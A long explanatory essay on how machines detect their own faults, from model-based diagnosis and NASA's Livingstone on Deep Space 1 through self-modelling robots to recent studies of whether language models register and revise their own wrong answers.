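Multiplier 2 cannot be the only broken part, because a wrong Y would have made G wrong too. In each of the double faults, the second fault cancels the effect of the first at G. If every part fails independently one time in a hundred, each double fault is about a hundred times less likely than a single one. De Kleer and Williams wrote a program that uses such probabilities to choose the next measurement. The best choice here is X, because it separates the two most likely explanations. If X is 6, adder 1 is most likely broken, and if X is 4, multiplier 1 is broken.

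Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, gave the method a general definition. Let SD be a description of how the system works when its parts are normal, OBS the observations, and AB(c) the statement that component c is abnormal. A diagnosis is a minimal set of components Δ for which

SD ∪ OBS ∪ {¬AB(c) : c is a component outside Δ}

is consistent. In other words, if one stops assuming that the components in Δ work properly, the contradiction between the description and the observations disappears, and no smaller part of Δ would be enough. The definition doesn't require any knowledge of how components fail. It only requires a description of how they behave when they work.

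The same reasoning applies to the robot in the corridor. Its wheels predicted 10 metres and its sensor read 13, so the two conflict, and either could be at fault. Suppose a camera then reads a door number that puts the robot at 13.1 metres. The camera now conflicts with the wheels too. Either the wheels slipped, or the sensor and the camera are both wrong in the same way, which is much less likely. If the door number had put the robot at 10.1 metres, the sensor would be the most likely source of the error.

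Someone may also have renumbered the doors, in which case the camera is working perfectly and the map is out of date. The robot can reach that diagnosis only if an engineer included the map among the things that can be wrong. In Reiter's theory, a diagnosis exists whenever the description and the observations do not contradict each other outright. A mistaken description will therefore often still produce a diagnosis, but one that identifies working parts as faulty.

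### Livingstone and Deep Space 1

In May 1999, NASA tested this kind of diagnosis in flight on its Deep Space 1 spacecraft. The software, called Remote Agent, consisted of a planner, an executive that carried out its plans, and Livingstone, which worked out the state of the hardware and suggested repairs. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes how it worked.

Livingstone's model listed the modes that each component could be in, including several kinds of failure. It treated the sensors as components that could fail, just like the things they measured:

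| Component | Number in the model | Possible modes |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 12 | On, off, popped on, popped off, stuck on, stuck off, unknown |
| Switch position sensor | 12 | Normal, stuck on, stuck off, unknown |
| Current sensor | 3 | Normal, unknown |
| Thruster valve | 8 | Normal, stuck closed, unknown |

Suppose the executive sent a command to turn on the camera. Livingstone received a copy of the command and predicted that the switch would now be on, so the position sensor should read "on" and current should be flowing. If the readings differed, it searched for the most likely combination of modes that fitted all of them. A position sensor that reads "off" while current flows is probably stuck. If there is no current either, the switch is more likely to be at fault. The "unknown" mode fits any behaviour, so Livingstone could conclude that a component had failed even if nobody had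 foreseen how.

The model was qualitative. For example, it recorded which way each thruster turns the spacecraft, but not by how much. This was enough to work out from the direction of the spacecraft's drift which thrusters might have failed. Bernard and colleagues modelled only the differences that would change the response. In one of the planned tests, an error in the spacecraft's orientation implied that one of two valves was stuck closed. Livingstone could not tell which, but switching to a different control mode would solve the problem in either case.

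After diagnosing a fault, Livingstone used the same model to find the least demanding set of commands that would restore what the executive needed, such as retrying a command or resetting a device. If every repair failed, the executive abandoned the plan, put the spacecraft into a standby state, and requested a new plan from the planner that allowed for the broken part. This is monitoring and control in Nelson and Narens's sense, connected by a model of the spacecraft.

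Williams and Nayak's *A Model-Based Approach to Reactive Self-Configuring Systems* (1996) describes an earlier test on the ground. Livingstone and its companion programs steered a simulated spacecraft into orbit around Saturn despite half a dozen or more failures, some of which were unanticipated bugs in the simulator.

The engineers could not count on any hardware breaking during the flight experiment, so they simulated all the hardware faults by feeding the software false readings. In the first run, which began on 17 May, the readings implied that the camera's switch was stuck on. Remote Agent tried to turn the camera off, failed, and made a new plan in which the camera stayed on.

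Two real problems then occurred, both in software. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) reports that on the morning of 18 May, the ground team noticed that Remote Agent had not shut down the ion engine on schedule. Two parts of the executive were each waiting for a signal from the other. This had never happened during ground testing, despite thousands of opportunities. Livingstone had a model of switches, valves and sensors, but not of the executive's internal timing, and spacecraft data indicated that Remote Agent was otherwise healthy. The engineers diagnosed the fault themselves by late that afternoon.

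They ran a new six-hour test on 21 May. This time a message about the state of the ion engine was lost on its way to Remote Agent, so Remote Agent's estimate of that state no longer matched the real one. The mismatch was harmless. Bernard and colleagues write that they knew the software was vulnerable to lost messages, and that resending the readings at regular intervals could have prevented the problem, but they had considered this beyond the scope of the experiment.

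JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) announced a complete success, and the experiment did meet its own objectives. The software detected the simulated faults, found ways around them and made new plans on board. But the engineers had chosen faults that Livingstone's model covered, so the flight provides little evidence of how often such a system would correctly diagnose faults in general. The two unplanned problems arose in software that the model left out.

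The original Livingstone kept only its best current explanation, which could turn out to be wrong when more readings arrived. According to Tech Briefs, NASA's next version, Livingstone2, tracks several explanations at once and can revise earlier diagnoses based on later observations. A robot that did the same in the corridor could keep both "the wheels slipped" and "the sensor failed" as possible explanations until it could use the next door number to decide between them.

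### Robots that learn their own bodies

NASA's engineers wrote Livingstone's model by hand. *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling* (Bongard, Zykov and Lipson, 2006) describes a robot that built a model of its own shape from experience. The robot had four legs, eight motorised joints and two sensors that measured the tilt of its body. Its software had no description of how its parts were connected and assumed only that they formed some flat arrangement of eight limbs.

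The robot began with an arbitrary movement and recorded how its body tilted. It then repeated a cycle:

1. It searched for 15 candidate models of its body that would explain the tilts it had recorded so far.
2. It simulated many possible movements on all 15 models and picked the movement for which their predictions disagreed the most.
3. It made that movement, recorded the result, and used it to improve the models.

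After 16 movements, the robot used its most accurate model to search in simulation for a way to walk. Choosing which movement to try resembles de Kleer and Williams's choice of which point in a circuit to measure. If all the models predict the same result for a movement, trying it cannot show which of them is wrong.

Bongard and colleagues compared this method with two others that chose movements at random but used the same number of movements and about as much computing. One made all 16 movements before modelling, while the other alternated between moving and modelling. They ran each method 30 times with the body intact, then removed part of one leg and ran each another 30 times, starting from the best model of the intact body.

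| | Random movements, then modelling | Random movements alternating with modelling | Movements chosen from the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that found the right body plan | 7 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| Average model error before damage | 9.6 cm | 9.7 cm | 7.3 cm |
| Average error in the length of the damaged leg | 5.6 cm | 4.6 cm | 2.2 cm |

The difference between 13 successes and 7 or 8 could be due to chance in samples of this size. The differences in average error are more convincing, particularly after the damage. The damaged leg was actually 9.7 centimetres long, so an error of 2.2 centimetres is still noticeable, but the model was good enough for the robot to find a new gait and keep moving forward.

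Even the best method got the body plan wrong in more than half of its runs, and the robot had no way to check its model against its real body. But it could measure how much its candidate models disagreed, which was an indirect sign of error. Across the 30 runs, disagreement and actual error had a correlation of 0.425. Models that agree are therefore more likely to be right, but the relationship is loose, and 15 models can share a mistake. Bongard and colleagues used the run with the most agreement as the starting point for the rest of the experiment.

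The robot's diagnosis also depended on which explanations its designers had allowed for. After the damage, its software held the body plan fixed and varied only the limb lengths, which was the right assumption for a broken leg. If a tilt sensor had come loose instead, the robot would presumably have looked for leg lengths that explained the strange readings, because it could not represent a faulty sensor. Livingstone's model included sensor faults but could not learn a new body.

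More recent robots learn models of their bodies from cameras. *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (2021) trained a neural network on a robot's random movements to predict which points in space the robot's body would occupy for any set of joint angles. Columbia Engineering reports that the model was accurate to about 1% of the robot's workspace. The robot could use it to plan movements around obstacles, and to detect and identify damage such as a broken motor.

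In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023) describe a robot that needs only a short, ordinary video of itself moving to learn its shape, how its joints move it, and how to control its motors. An engineer doesn't have to supply a description of its joints. They report that the robot used this model of itself to plan movements accurately, detect abnormalities and recover from damage. The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in February 2025. In The Engineer's *Robots learn resilience by observing their motions* (2025), Hu imagined a future robot arm in a car factory that gets knocked out of alignment, watches itself, adjusts its movements and returns to welding, but the team did not test this in a factory.

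MIT CSAIL's *Robots that know themselves* describes a separate project in which a system controls a soft robotic hand using only a single camera, with no sensors inside the hand. This is cheap and works for bodies that are hard to describe with equations, but it has the same problem as in the corridor. If someone nudges the camera, every part of the hand will appear to have moved, and the system has no second source it can use to check whether it really did.

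### Networks that model their own processing

A robot's body is outside its software, and the robot's sensors can measure it. A few experiments have instead given neural networks a model of what is currently happening inside them.

Wilterson and Graziano (2021) tested an idea from Graziano's attention schema theory, which holds that the brain controls its attention using a simplified model of that attention. They trained an artificial agent to catch a falling ball. The agent's view was noisy except within a small "spotlight" that it could move, so it had to keep the spotlight on the ball. In one version, the agent also received an attention schema, a simple representation of the spotlight's current position.

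With the schema, the agent learned to steer the spotlight and catch the ball. When Wilterson and Graziano switched the schema off after training, the agent's performance fell sharply. That alone is weak evidence, because almost any network will do badly if it loses an input it has learned to rely on. Agents trained without a schema from the start provided stronger evidence, because they learned poorly even though their other inputs in principle contained enough information for the task.

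Piefke and colleagues (2024) then asked when an agent would develop such a schema on its own. They trained a similar agent on a similar ball-catching task and gave it spare memory with no assigned purpose. The agent learned to track its attention in this memory when it could not easily tell from its visual input where its attention was. Such a schema therefore seems useful mainly when an agent cannot simply see where it is attending.

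In Wilterson and Graziano's experiment, the agent used an attention schema, a model of its own attention, for control. The researchers supplied an accurate schema, so the agent never had to detect a difference between where the schema placed its attention and where its attention actually was. An experiment on error detection would move the agent's attention spotlight without updating the schema and test whether the agent detects the mismatch.

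Premakumar and colleagues (2024) gave networks a task that includes a prediction error about themselves. They trained networks to classify images or text and, at the same time, to predict some of their own activations. If a is the vector of activations and â the network's prediction of it, training minimised a total of roughly the form

(classification error) + w × ‖a − â‖²

where w sets how much the self-prediction counts. A network can reduce the second term in two ways. It can become better at predicting its activations, or it can change the activations so that they are easier to predict.

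Across three classification tasks and several network designs, networks that predicted themselves became simpler than those that did not. Their weights were spread over a narrower range, and they scored lower on a mathematical measure of complexity. The effect grew as the researchers increased w. Premakumar and colleagues suggest that this simplification may explain some of the benefits that other researchers have found in self-models.

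Given this result, a small self-prediction error does not show that a network has a detailed model of itself, because its activations may just have become more predictable. The experiment also used the prediction error only to adjust the weights during training. The networks did not use it afterwards to judge whether a particular answer was suspect, as self-monitoring would require.

### Agents that predict the results of their actions

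A language-model agent is a language model that works in a loop. It takes an action, such as running a program or searching the web, reads the result and chooses its next action. At each step, it can compare a prediction with an observation. For example, an agent that has just fixed a bug could write down that all 12 of a program's tests should now pass, then run them. If only 11 pass, the possible causes are similar to those for the robot in the corridor. The agent may have misunderstood the code, its edit may not have been saved, the testing tool may have reported an old result, or another program may have changed a file.

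A prediction must be specific to expose an error. Almost any result is compatible with "The program should work better now." The check should also be independent of the prediction. A robot's sensor doesn't depend on the model that predicted its reading, but in an agent the same language model may write the prediction, read the result and judge whether they match. If it has misunderstood the task, the misunderstanding can affect all three steps. Running real tests helps because the number that pass doesn't depend on what the model expected.

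Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026) argue in *Agentic Cognitive Depth* that most current agent frameworks lack a component that monitors the whole run. Many agents can reflect on a failed attempt and try again, but this usually revises only a single answer. An agent might repair each failed step without detecting that the failures have a common cause. The paper proposes adding a monitor that follows the agent's progress and a controller that steps in when the monitor signals a problem.

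They also define the agent's world model more broadly than a transition model. It is whatever record the agent keeps of how its environment works, what its tools do, what the task requires, and what the agent itself can and cannot do, as long as the agent can use that record to choose or check its actions. The part about the agent's own abilities is a self-model. If developers store the record outside the language model, they can inspect it when something goes wrong, much as NASA's engineers could inspect Livingstone's estimate of each switch's state. A separate program can also check some of the record's contents, so developers don't have to rely on the language model to check its own predictions.

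Upreti and colleagues suggest testing whether an agent can tell different errors apart by planting three kinds of error in the results its tools return. A syntax error might be a message that a command is badly formed, and a capability error might be a message that the tool cannot do what the agent asked. A semantic error is a result that looks normal but has the wrong content. A good agent should respond differently to each, for instance by correcting the command after a syntax error and switching tools after a capability error. Repeating the same call every time would show that it had registered a failure without diagnosing it. Semantic errors test prediction best because they come without an error message, so an agent can catch one only if the result violates its expectations or if it checks the result against another source.

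Upreti and colleagues leave the benchmark itself to future work, so their proposal has no results. PreAct, which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2024, has been tested on actual tasks. Before each action, the language model predicts what might happen. When it next plans, it considers how the real outcome differed from the prediction. Agents using PreAct did better on complex tasks than agents using ReAct, a common method in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting.

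An agent that compares its predictions with results could beat ReAct even if the comparison doesn't help, because making a prediction forces the model to think further ahead, which could improve its choice of action. To separate the effect of predicting from that of comparing, researchers would have to keep the prediction and remove only the comparison, for example by deleting the prediction from the agent's context before the result arrives. A stricter control would swap in a prediction from an unrelated step, so that the agent still made a comparison but with the wrong prediction. If the comparison matters, agents with swapped predictions should miss more planted semantic errors and raise more false alarms.

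## Does a language model register that its own answer is wrong?

A robot can compare a predicted sensor reading with the real one, but a language model answering a trivia question from memory has nothing similar to compare its answer with. If it registers a mistake before anyone points it out, the information has to come from its own processing.

It is not obvious how that could happen. Suppose a model assigns these probabilities to the possible answers to "What is the capital of Australia?":

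- Sydney: 0.40
- Canberra: 0.35
- Melbourne: 0.25

The model answers "Sydney" because that answer has the highest probability. If it checks the answer against the same three probabilities, Sydney still ranks highest, so the check cannot favour a different answer.

### First-order and second-order confidence

Researchers who study decision-making call confidence first-order if it comes from the signal that selected the answer. For a question x, the model gives the answer ŷ with the highest probability p(y | x), and its first-order confidence is p(ŷ | x). Second-order confidence comes from a partly separate evaluation of the question and the chosen answer together, so it can be low even when p(ŷ | x) is high.

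Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) write in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* that a purely first-order system cannot detect its errors. This is true if detecting an error means preferring another answer. But in the example above, the first-order numbers imply a 60% chance that "Sydney" is wrong. A system with only those numbers could sensibly decline to answer, though it could not find a better answer.

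First-order confidence can be a very good guide to whether an answer is right. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) asked models two-choice questions about pictures, such as which of two patches had the higher contrast, and measured the gap between the scores the model gave the two answers. In an ideal observer, clearer pictures widen this gap when the answer is right and narrow it when the answer is wrong, because strong evidence can mislead only by a small margin. Qwen 2.5 7B showed this pattern in all three of its perceptual tasks. Models that could abstain withheld their low-gap answers and were nearly always right on the rest. In more complex visual reasoning, the gap still predicted which answers were right, but the full pattern disappeared.

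A transformer could also form second-order confidence. When it chooses the first word of an answer, the answer does not exist yet, but once it has written the answer, later positions can attend to both the question and the complete answer. People can similarly recognise a wrong name without being able to recall the right one. In a related case, Qwen2.5-72B picked "unilateralism" from four options but could not produce the word from its definition.

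### Earlier evidence and where it stands

"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" (Kadavath et al., Anthropic, 2022) reported that the probabilities large language models gave their answers to multiple-choice and true-or-false questions roughly matched how often those answers were right.

That finding has held up better for probabilities than for the confidence models state in words. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, compared the two using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Across four models that answered without written reasoning, the AUROC was 0.62 to 0.80 for probabilities and 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence. In models that reason first, stated confidence did better in four of seven comparisons,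 perhaps because much of their uncertainty arises before the final answer.

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on language models' activations to separate true statements from false ones. The classifiers did better than methods based on output probabilities. Later studies also found information in activations that is missing from models' outputs. For example, *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes questions on which probes scored 0.6 to 0.8 while stated confidence was close to chance.

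It is less clear that such classifiers detect a general signal of truth. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that directions learned from factual recall carried over to similar recall tasks, but did much worse on most counting tasks and on multi-step arithmetic. A probe trained directly on one of the counting tasks could separate true from false, so the information was present in the model but in a different direction.

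A third line of work looked for representations of what a model has knowledge about. In 2024, Ferrando and colleagues found features in Gemma models that respond to familiar people, places and works, and others that respond to unfamiliar ones. Changing these features could make a model refuse questions about familiar names or invent facts about unfamiliar ones. The features are a simple self-model because they concern the model's own knowledge and influence what it does.

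Familiarity with a name does not guarantee a right answer, however. A model may claim that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the two names are strongly associated. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives this example and describes Obama as having studied in Chicago for a time. He worked there and studied elsewhere, but the association is real. To find such errors, Cheang and colleagues blocked attention from the words for the person or thing in the question. They classed a wrong answer as driven by association if the blocking changed the model's predictions more than it did for the average right answer.

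Of 12,293 answers from Llama-3-8B, 3,506 were right, 1,406 were wrong through association, and 7,381 were wrong without a strong association. Existing detectors separated errors without a strong association from right answers with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93, but scored only 0.48 to 0.69 on errors driven by association. Training the model to refuse worked on 82% of the errors without a strong association, but on only 33% of those driven by association. A familiarity signal is therefore unlikely to catch a wrong birthplace for Obama, though it can help a model avoid inventing one for an unfamiliar person.

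### A confidence signal stored after the answer

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues tested whether a model works out its confidence in an answer only when asked to state it, or has already evaluated the answer by then. They gave Gemma 3 27B trivia questions with its own answers, each followed by a line break and then a request to rate its confidence. The line break is a token, and its activations cannot depend on the request because attention carries information only from earlier tokens to later ones.

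The researchers copied the line-break activations from a low-confidence answer by Gemma to a high-confidence one. Gemma's stated confidence in the second answer fell, although the question and answer had not changed. The reverse swap raised its stated confidence. Swaps between two answers with similar confidence had no such effect, so the activations carried information about confidence and not just the content of the other answer.

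In a version with a shorter prompt, Kumaran and colleagues also stopped the position that produces the rating from attending to the line break. This changed up to 21% of the ratings, compared with about 10% when they blocked attention to a neighbouring token as a control. Blocking attention from the same position to the question and answer had no more effect than the control. The model therefore seems mostly to retrieve an evaluation it has already made.

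This evaluation reflects more than the answer's probability. Six measures based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the line-break activations explained 38%. Changing the activations that produce the first word of the answer had no effect on stated confidence. These results fit a second-order account. But stated confidence was no better at identifying right answers than the average log-probability of the answer's tokens (AUROC 0.71 against 0.75).

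### Answer, verify, revise

Later in 2026, the Google DeepMind group tested whether the same signal helps a model detect and correct errors. Gemma 3 27B went through three steps on 7,227 questions from TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions:

1. It gave a short answer, without reasoning, and rated its confidence.
2. It received the question and its answer again and replied "Y" or "N" to say whether the answer was correct.
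3. It received the question, the answer and its verdict, and gave the answer that it now believed to be correct.

GPT-4o marked the answers at the first and third steps. The researchers read the activations at the line break after the answer in the second step, just before the instruction to verify, and trained probes on them to predict what Gemma would do. The table gives AUROC scores for the probes and for measures based on Gemma's outputs.

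| What the researchers predicted | Answers included | Answer's log-probability | Stated confidence | Combined measures | Line-break probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma's verdict | 7,223, right and wrong | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Gemma's verdict | 1,764 wrong | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Whether it changed its answer | 1,764 wrong | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Whether the new answer was right | 856 wrong, then changed | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

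The combined measures in the first row include whether the answer was right, and those in the last two rows include how strongly Gemma favoured "Y" over "N". The second row is the best evidence for second-order confidence. Among wrong answers, log-probability hardly helped to predict which ones Gemma would reject, but the probe predicted this almost perfectly from activations before the request to verify.

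The 0.99 in the first row measures how well the probe predicted Gemma's verdict, not how well either the probe or Gemma detected errors. The probe's score correlated at 0.91 with the strength of the verdict, but at only 0.46 with whether the answer was right. Gemma approved about 69% of its wrong answers.

The last row shows how well each measure predicted whether Gemma could fix an error. None of the outward measures did clearly better than chance, while the probe scored 0.61, a real but weak effect. On a second task, classifying how two sentences relate, the probe scored 0.86. Gemma had only three labels to choose from there, so a revision was much more likely to succeed.

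A probe might only detect that a question is hard. The researchers therefore sampled 20 answers to each question to estimate how reliably Gemma could answer it. A probe for this reliability used a direction almost perpendicular to the one for the verdict. That alone is weak evidence, because directions in a space with 5,376 dimensions are often almost perpendicular. Stronger evidence is that, after the researchers accounted for reliability, the line-break probe still improved predictions of which answers Gemma would change.

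### Does the signal affect the verdict?

To test whether the line-break signal influences verification, the researchers used d′, a standard measure of how well someone distinguishes two kinds of item. It is

d′ = z(share of right answers approved) − z(share of wrong answers approved)

where z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. If Gemma approved right and wrong answers equally often, d′ would be 0. On the full set of questions it approved about 98.5% of right answers and 69% of wrong ones, which gives 2.17 − 0.50 = 1.67.

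The interventions used a smaller set of 1,000 questions, on which d′ was 1.17. Replacing the answer's tokens with an average over other answers reduced d′ to 0.09. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone, in one layer, raised it to 0.89, about 74% of the way back to 1.17. Restoring the next token had no effect, even though a probe could read the verdict there too. The line break therefore holds enough information to support most of Gemma's ability to detect errors.

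Gemma does not depend on the line break, however. When the researchers replaced the line-break activations with an average and left everything else intact, d′ barely changed. Replacing the activations at the last token of the answer instead reduced d′ to 0.82 at layer 27, and replacing both reduced it to 0.31. The two positions therefore seem to carry overlapping information. Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller model, gave similar results.

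Gemma was also much better at rejecting wrong answers that it had not produced. On 1,929 questions, it approved 59% of its own wrong answers, 31% of plausible wrong answers from GPT-4o, and 2% of answers from unrelated subjects. The wording was always the same and did not mention whose answer it was. Gemma's own errors are a biased sample, though, because they occur on questions where its knowledge has already failed. It could often replace GPT-4o's wrong answers with the right ones because it could already answer those questions correctly.

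### Error or lack of commitment?

Kumaran's study of reported confidence suggests that the signal after the answer reflects whether the model will stand by its answer more than whether the answer is right. Models first answered a question and rated their confidence, then chose between giving that answer to an imaginary user and replying "I don't know". In Gemma 4 31B, a probe on activations just after the answer predicted this choice with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted whether the answer was right with an AUROC of only 0.66. Before the model had answered, the scores were 0.68 for the choice and 0.53 for correctness, so most of this information appeared only with the answer.

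In models without written reasoning, stated confidence seems to carry information about whether the model will withhold an answer that is not evidence about whether the answer is correct. Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that the answer's probability could account for. What remained still predicted whether the model withheld the answer, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance, at 0.49. A simpler explanation is that stated confidence is a noisy estimate of correctness and the model withholds any answer below a certain level, which would also make confidence predict withholding better than correctness. Answer probability is an imperfect measure of the evidence a model has, but if the remainder were just more evidence about correctness, it should have predicted correctness too.

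In the verification study, Gemma registered that some of its answers were wrong, and it rejected wrong answers far more often than right ones. But the internal signal mainly predicted whether Gemma would accept or reject an answer. If Gemma is ready to defend a false answer, reading that signal more accurately will mostly reveal this readiness.

### When does revision help?

Based on the verification study's results, Gemma would answer 755 of 1,000 typical questions correctly and 245 incorrectly. At the verification step it would reject about 75 of the wrong answers and, judging from its reported sensitivity and bias, about 11 of the right ones.

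Gemma would then change about 73 of the 75 wrong answers it had rejected and about 46 of the 170 wrong answers it had approved. Roughly a third of these 119 new answers would be right, which adds about 40 correct answers. Gemma's accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%, a net gain of 37 correct answers per 1,000, so it must also have changed about three right answers to wrong ones.

More than a third of the successful revisions therefore came after a verdict that the wrong answer was correct. The line-break probe predicted which of these errors Gemma would change with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.56 for the outward measures. The yes-or-no verdict evidently doesn't capture all the uncertainty in the activations. The revisions may also have succeeded because Gemma often wrote out some reasoning when it revised, which it couldn't do in its first answer. To separate these explanations, researchers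 could let Gemma answer the original question again with reasoning allowed, without showing it the first answer or the verdict.

Revising an answer is worthwhile if the replacement is more likely to be right than the original. Only 11 of the 86 answers that Gemma rejected (13%) were right, so replacing them with answers that are right a third of the time would be an improvement. Of the answers it approved, 81% were right, so replacing them all at that success rate would reduce their accuracy to a third.

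The condition for a whole set of questions depends on four quantities. Let a be the share of answers that are right at first, r the share of wrong answers that the model changes, s the share of those changes that succeed, and d the share of right answers that it spoils. The new accuracy is

a′ = a + (1 − a) r s − a d

Revision raises accuracy if it fixes more answers than it spoils, which means

d < r s (1 − a) / a

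For Gemma, a is 0.755, r is about 0.485 and s is about 0.34. With these values, revision would lower accuracy only if it made more than 5.4% of the model's right answers wrong, and it made only about 0.5% wrong. For a model that was right 95% of the time, with the same r and s, the limit would be only 0.9%, because a more accurate model has fewer errors to fix and more right answers to lose.

The quantities r and s may also change as models improve. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) found that GPT-3.5 solved 66% of a set of maths problems and corrected its errors at 1.6 times the rate of a stronger DeepSeek model. The errors a stronger model still makes may be harder to fix.

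### Signals that models use and detectors that outsiders train

A model can also act on doubt by withholding its answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first without and then with an option to abstain. Low confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second much better than question difficulty did. In Gemma 3 27B, they also extracted a direction for high confidence. Adding it to the activations made the model abstain less often, and subtracting it had the opposite effect.

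This is evidence of control as well as monitoring, but the method Kumaran and colleagues used to find the direction has a weakness. They compared questions where Gemma strongly preferred its best answer over abstaining and questions where that preference was weak. The direction could therefore represent either confidence in the answer or a tendency to abstain, and moving activations along it would change how often Gemma abstains in either case.

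External detectors do not change the model's behaviour. *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (Ghasemabadi and Niu, 2025) introduces Gnosis, a small network that reads a language model's activations and attention patterns across its whole response. Gnosis compresses them to a fixed size and estimates the probability that the answer is right. Training adjusts only Gnosis's parameters, of which there are about five million, and not the language model's.

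On answers from Qwen3 1.7B, Gnosis had an AUROC of 0.95 for maths, 0.87 for trivia and 0.80 for academic questions. A simpler probe scored 0.86, 0.71 and 0.69. Gnosis often did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far larger model that judged the written answers, but on maths answers from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Gemini scored 0.92 and Gnosis 0.85.

Ghasemabadi and Niu call Gnosis a "self-awareness mechanism", but the language model never receives Gnosis's estimate. Gnosis is therefore closer to Nelson and Narens's "spylike" mechanism, which monitors but does not control. Engineers could connect Gnosis to a controller that stops a response when failure looks likely. The combined system would monitor and control itself, but the language model inside it would work as before.

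Such detectors need not rely on information private to the model that wrote the answer. Ghasemabadi and Niu trained Gnosis on Qwen3 1.7B and used it to judge a 4B model's answers. It scored 0.93 for maths and 0.86 for trivia, almost as high as a version trained on the larger model, which scored 0.96 and 0.89. *Grounding Probes* (2026) detects unsupported claims from the activations of a separate model that reads the text. Leaving a particular text-writing model out of the training data lowered the AUROC by only about 0.02. Some errors are therefore visible to any capable reader, and a detector can find them without access to anything like self-knowledge.

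### Truth or difficulty?

A detector can also score well by recognising hard questions. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* trained probes on activations recorded before a model began its answer. The probes predicted success on maths and coding problems much better than the problems' length or wording did. They also captured difficulty specific to the model, distinct from what people find difficult. Such predictions could help a system decide when to spend more time on a problem or pass it to a stronger model. But a signal recorded before the answer cannot show which of two attempts at the same problem went wrong.

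*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compares right and wrong attempts at the same question. It studies models that pass their activations through the same layers repeatedly, and it uses only the part of each response before the final answer. Across different questions, using activations raised the AUROC by about 0.05 over a baseline that used answer probabilities and features of the question. In pairs of right and wrong attempts at the same question, a probe scored the right attempt higher 74% of the time.

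A second set of pairs suggested a simpler explanation for that result than a signal about the particular attempt. In 78% of these pairs, the correct attempt took longer to reach its final answer, and the probe's score followed this difference in timing. A program that used only the words in the same stretch of text picked the correct attempt in 76% of pairs, compared with 71% for the probe.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) also compares activations with the wording of the prompt. For predicting whether an answer was right, activations added at most about three percentage points of accuracy, which was within the variation between test runs. They were more useful for predicting whether a model would refuse to answer or make something up, adding 7.4 points overall and 9.6 on questions about events after the model's training data ended. The paper attributes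 this difference to refusal being the model's own decision, which its activations must encode somewhere, whereas correctness also depends on the world and the model need not represent it at all.

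## Which of its internal representations can a language model report and reason with?

A language model writing in lines of a fixed width has to track each line's length, and it starts new lines at roughly the right point. It might still be unable to state the number of characters or do arithmetic with it, because the count could be in a form that only the line-breaking part of the network can use. In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues of which representations its Claude models can use more widely. The paper concludes that a small set of internal patterns, each linked to a word, supports both what the models can report and much of the reasoning they do without writing it down.

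The study takes its framework from global workspace theory, a theory of the brain that Bernard Baars introduced in 1988. According to the theory, the brain has many specialised processors that work in parallel and largely in isolation. Information becomes available for speech, reasoning and deliberate action when it enters a small shared workspace that all the processors can read. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, explain the version they developed with Jean-Pierre Changeux, in which neurons with long connections across the cortex share the information. People can usually describe what is in the workspace, but they can't describe processing that never enters it, such as how they keep their balance.

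### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues began by looking for representations that a model could put into words if the occasion arose. For each layer ℓ, they computed a matrix:

J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ]

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t in the text, and h_final,t′ is the residual stream at the end of the network, at the same position or a later one. The fraction is a Jacobian, a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th number of the final vector changes as the j-th number of the earlier vector changes. E is the average over positions and over a thousand passages of ordinary text.

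To read an activation h_ℓ, the Jacobian lens computes

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Multiplying by J_ℓ is a shortcut that replaces all the layers after ℓ, and norm rescales the result. W_U and softmax, the model's usual last step, then give every token a probability. This produces a ranked list of the words that the activation, on average, makes the model more likely to write, now or later.

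The averaging separates a concept from how any one text uses it. In a question about legs, pushing the activations towards "spider" might raise the scores of "spider" and "eight". In a story about a garden, the same push might raise "spider" and "web". Over a thousand unrelated texts, the effect on "spider" remains, while the effects on "eight" and "web" mostly average out.

Including later outputs also matters. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, gives an example in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a collection of responses that Anthropic invited. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it retrieves facts about him, including that he played basketball. The next word is unlikely to be "basketball", but the model may well use the word later.

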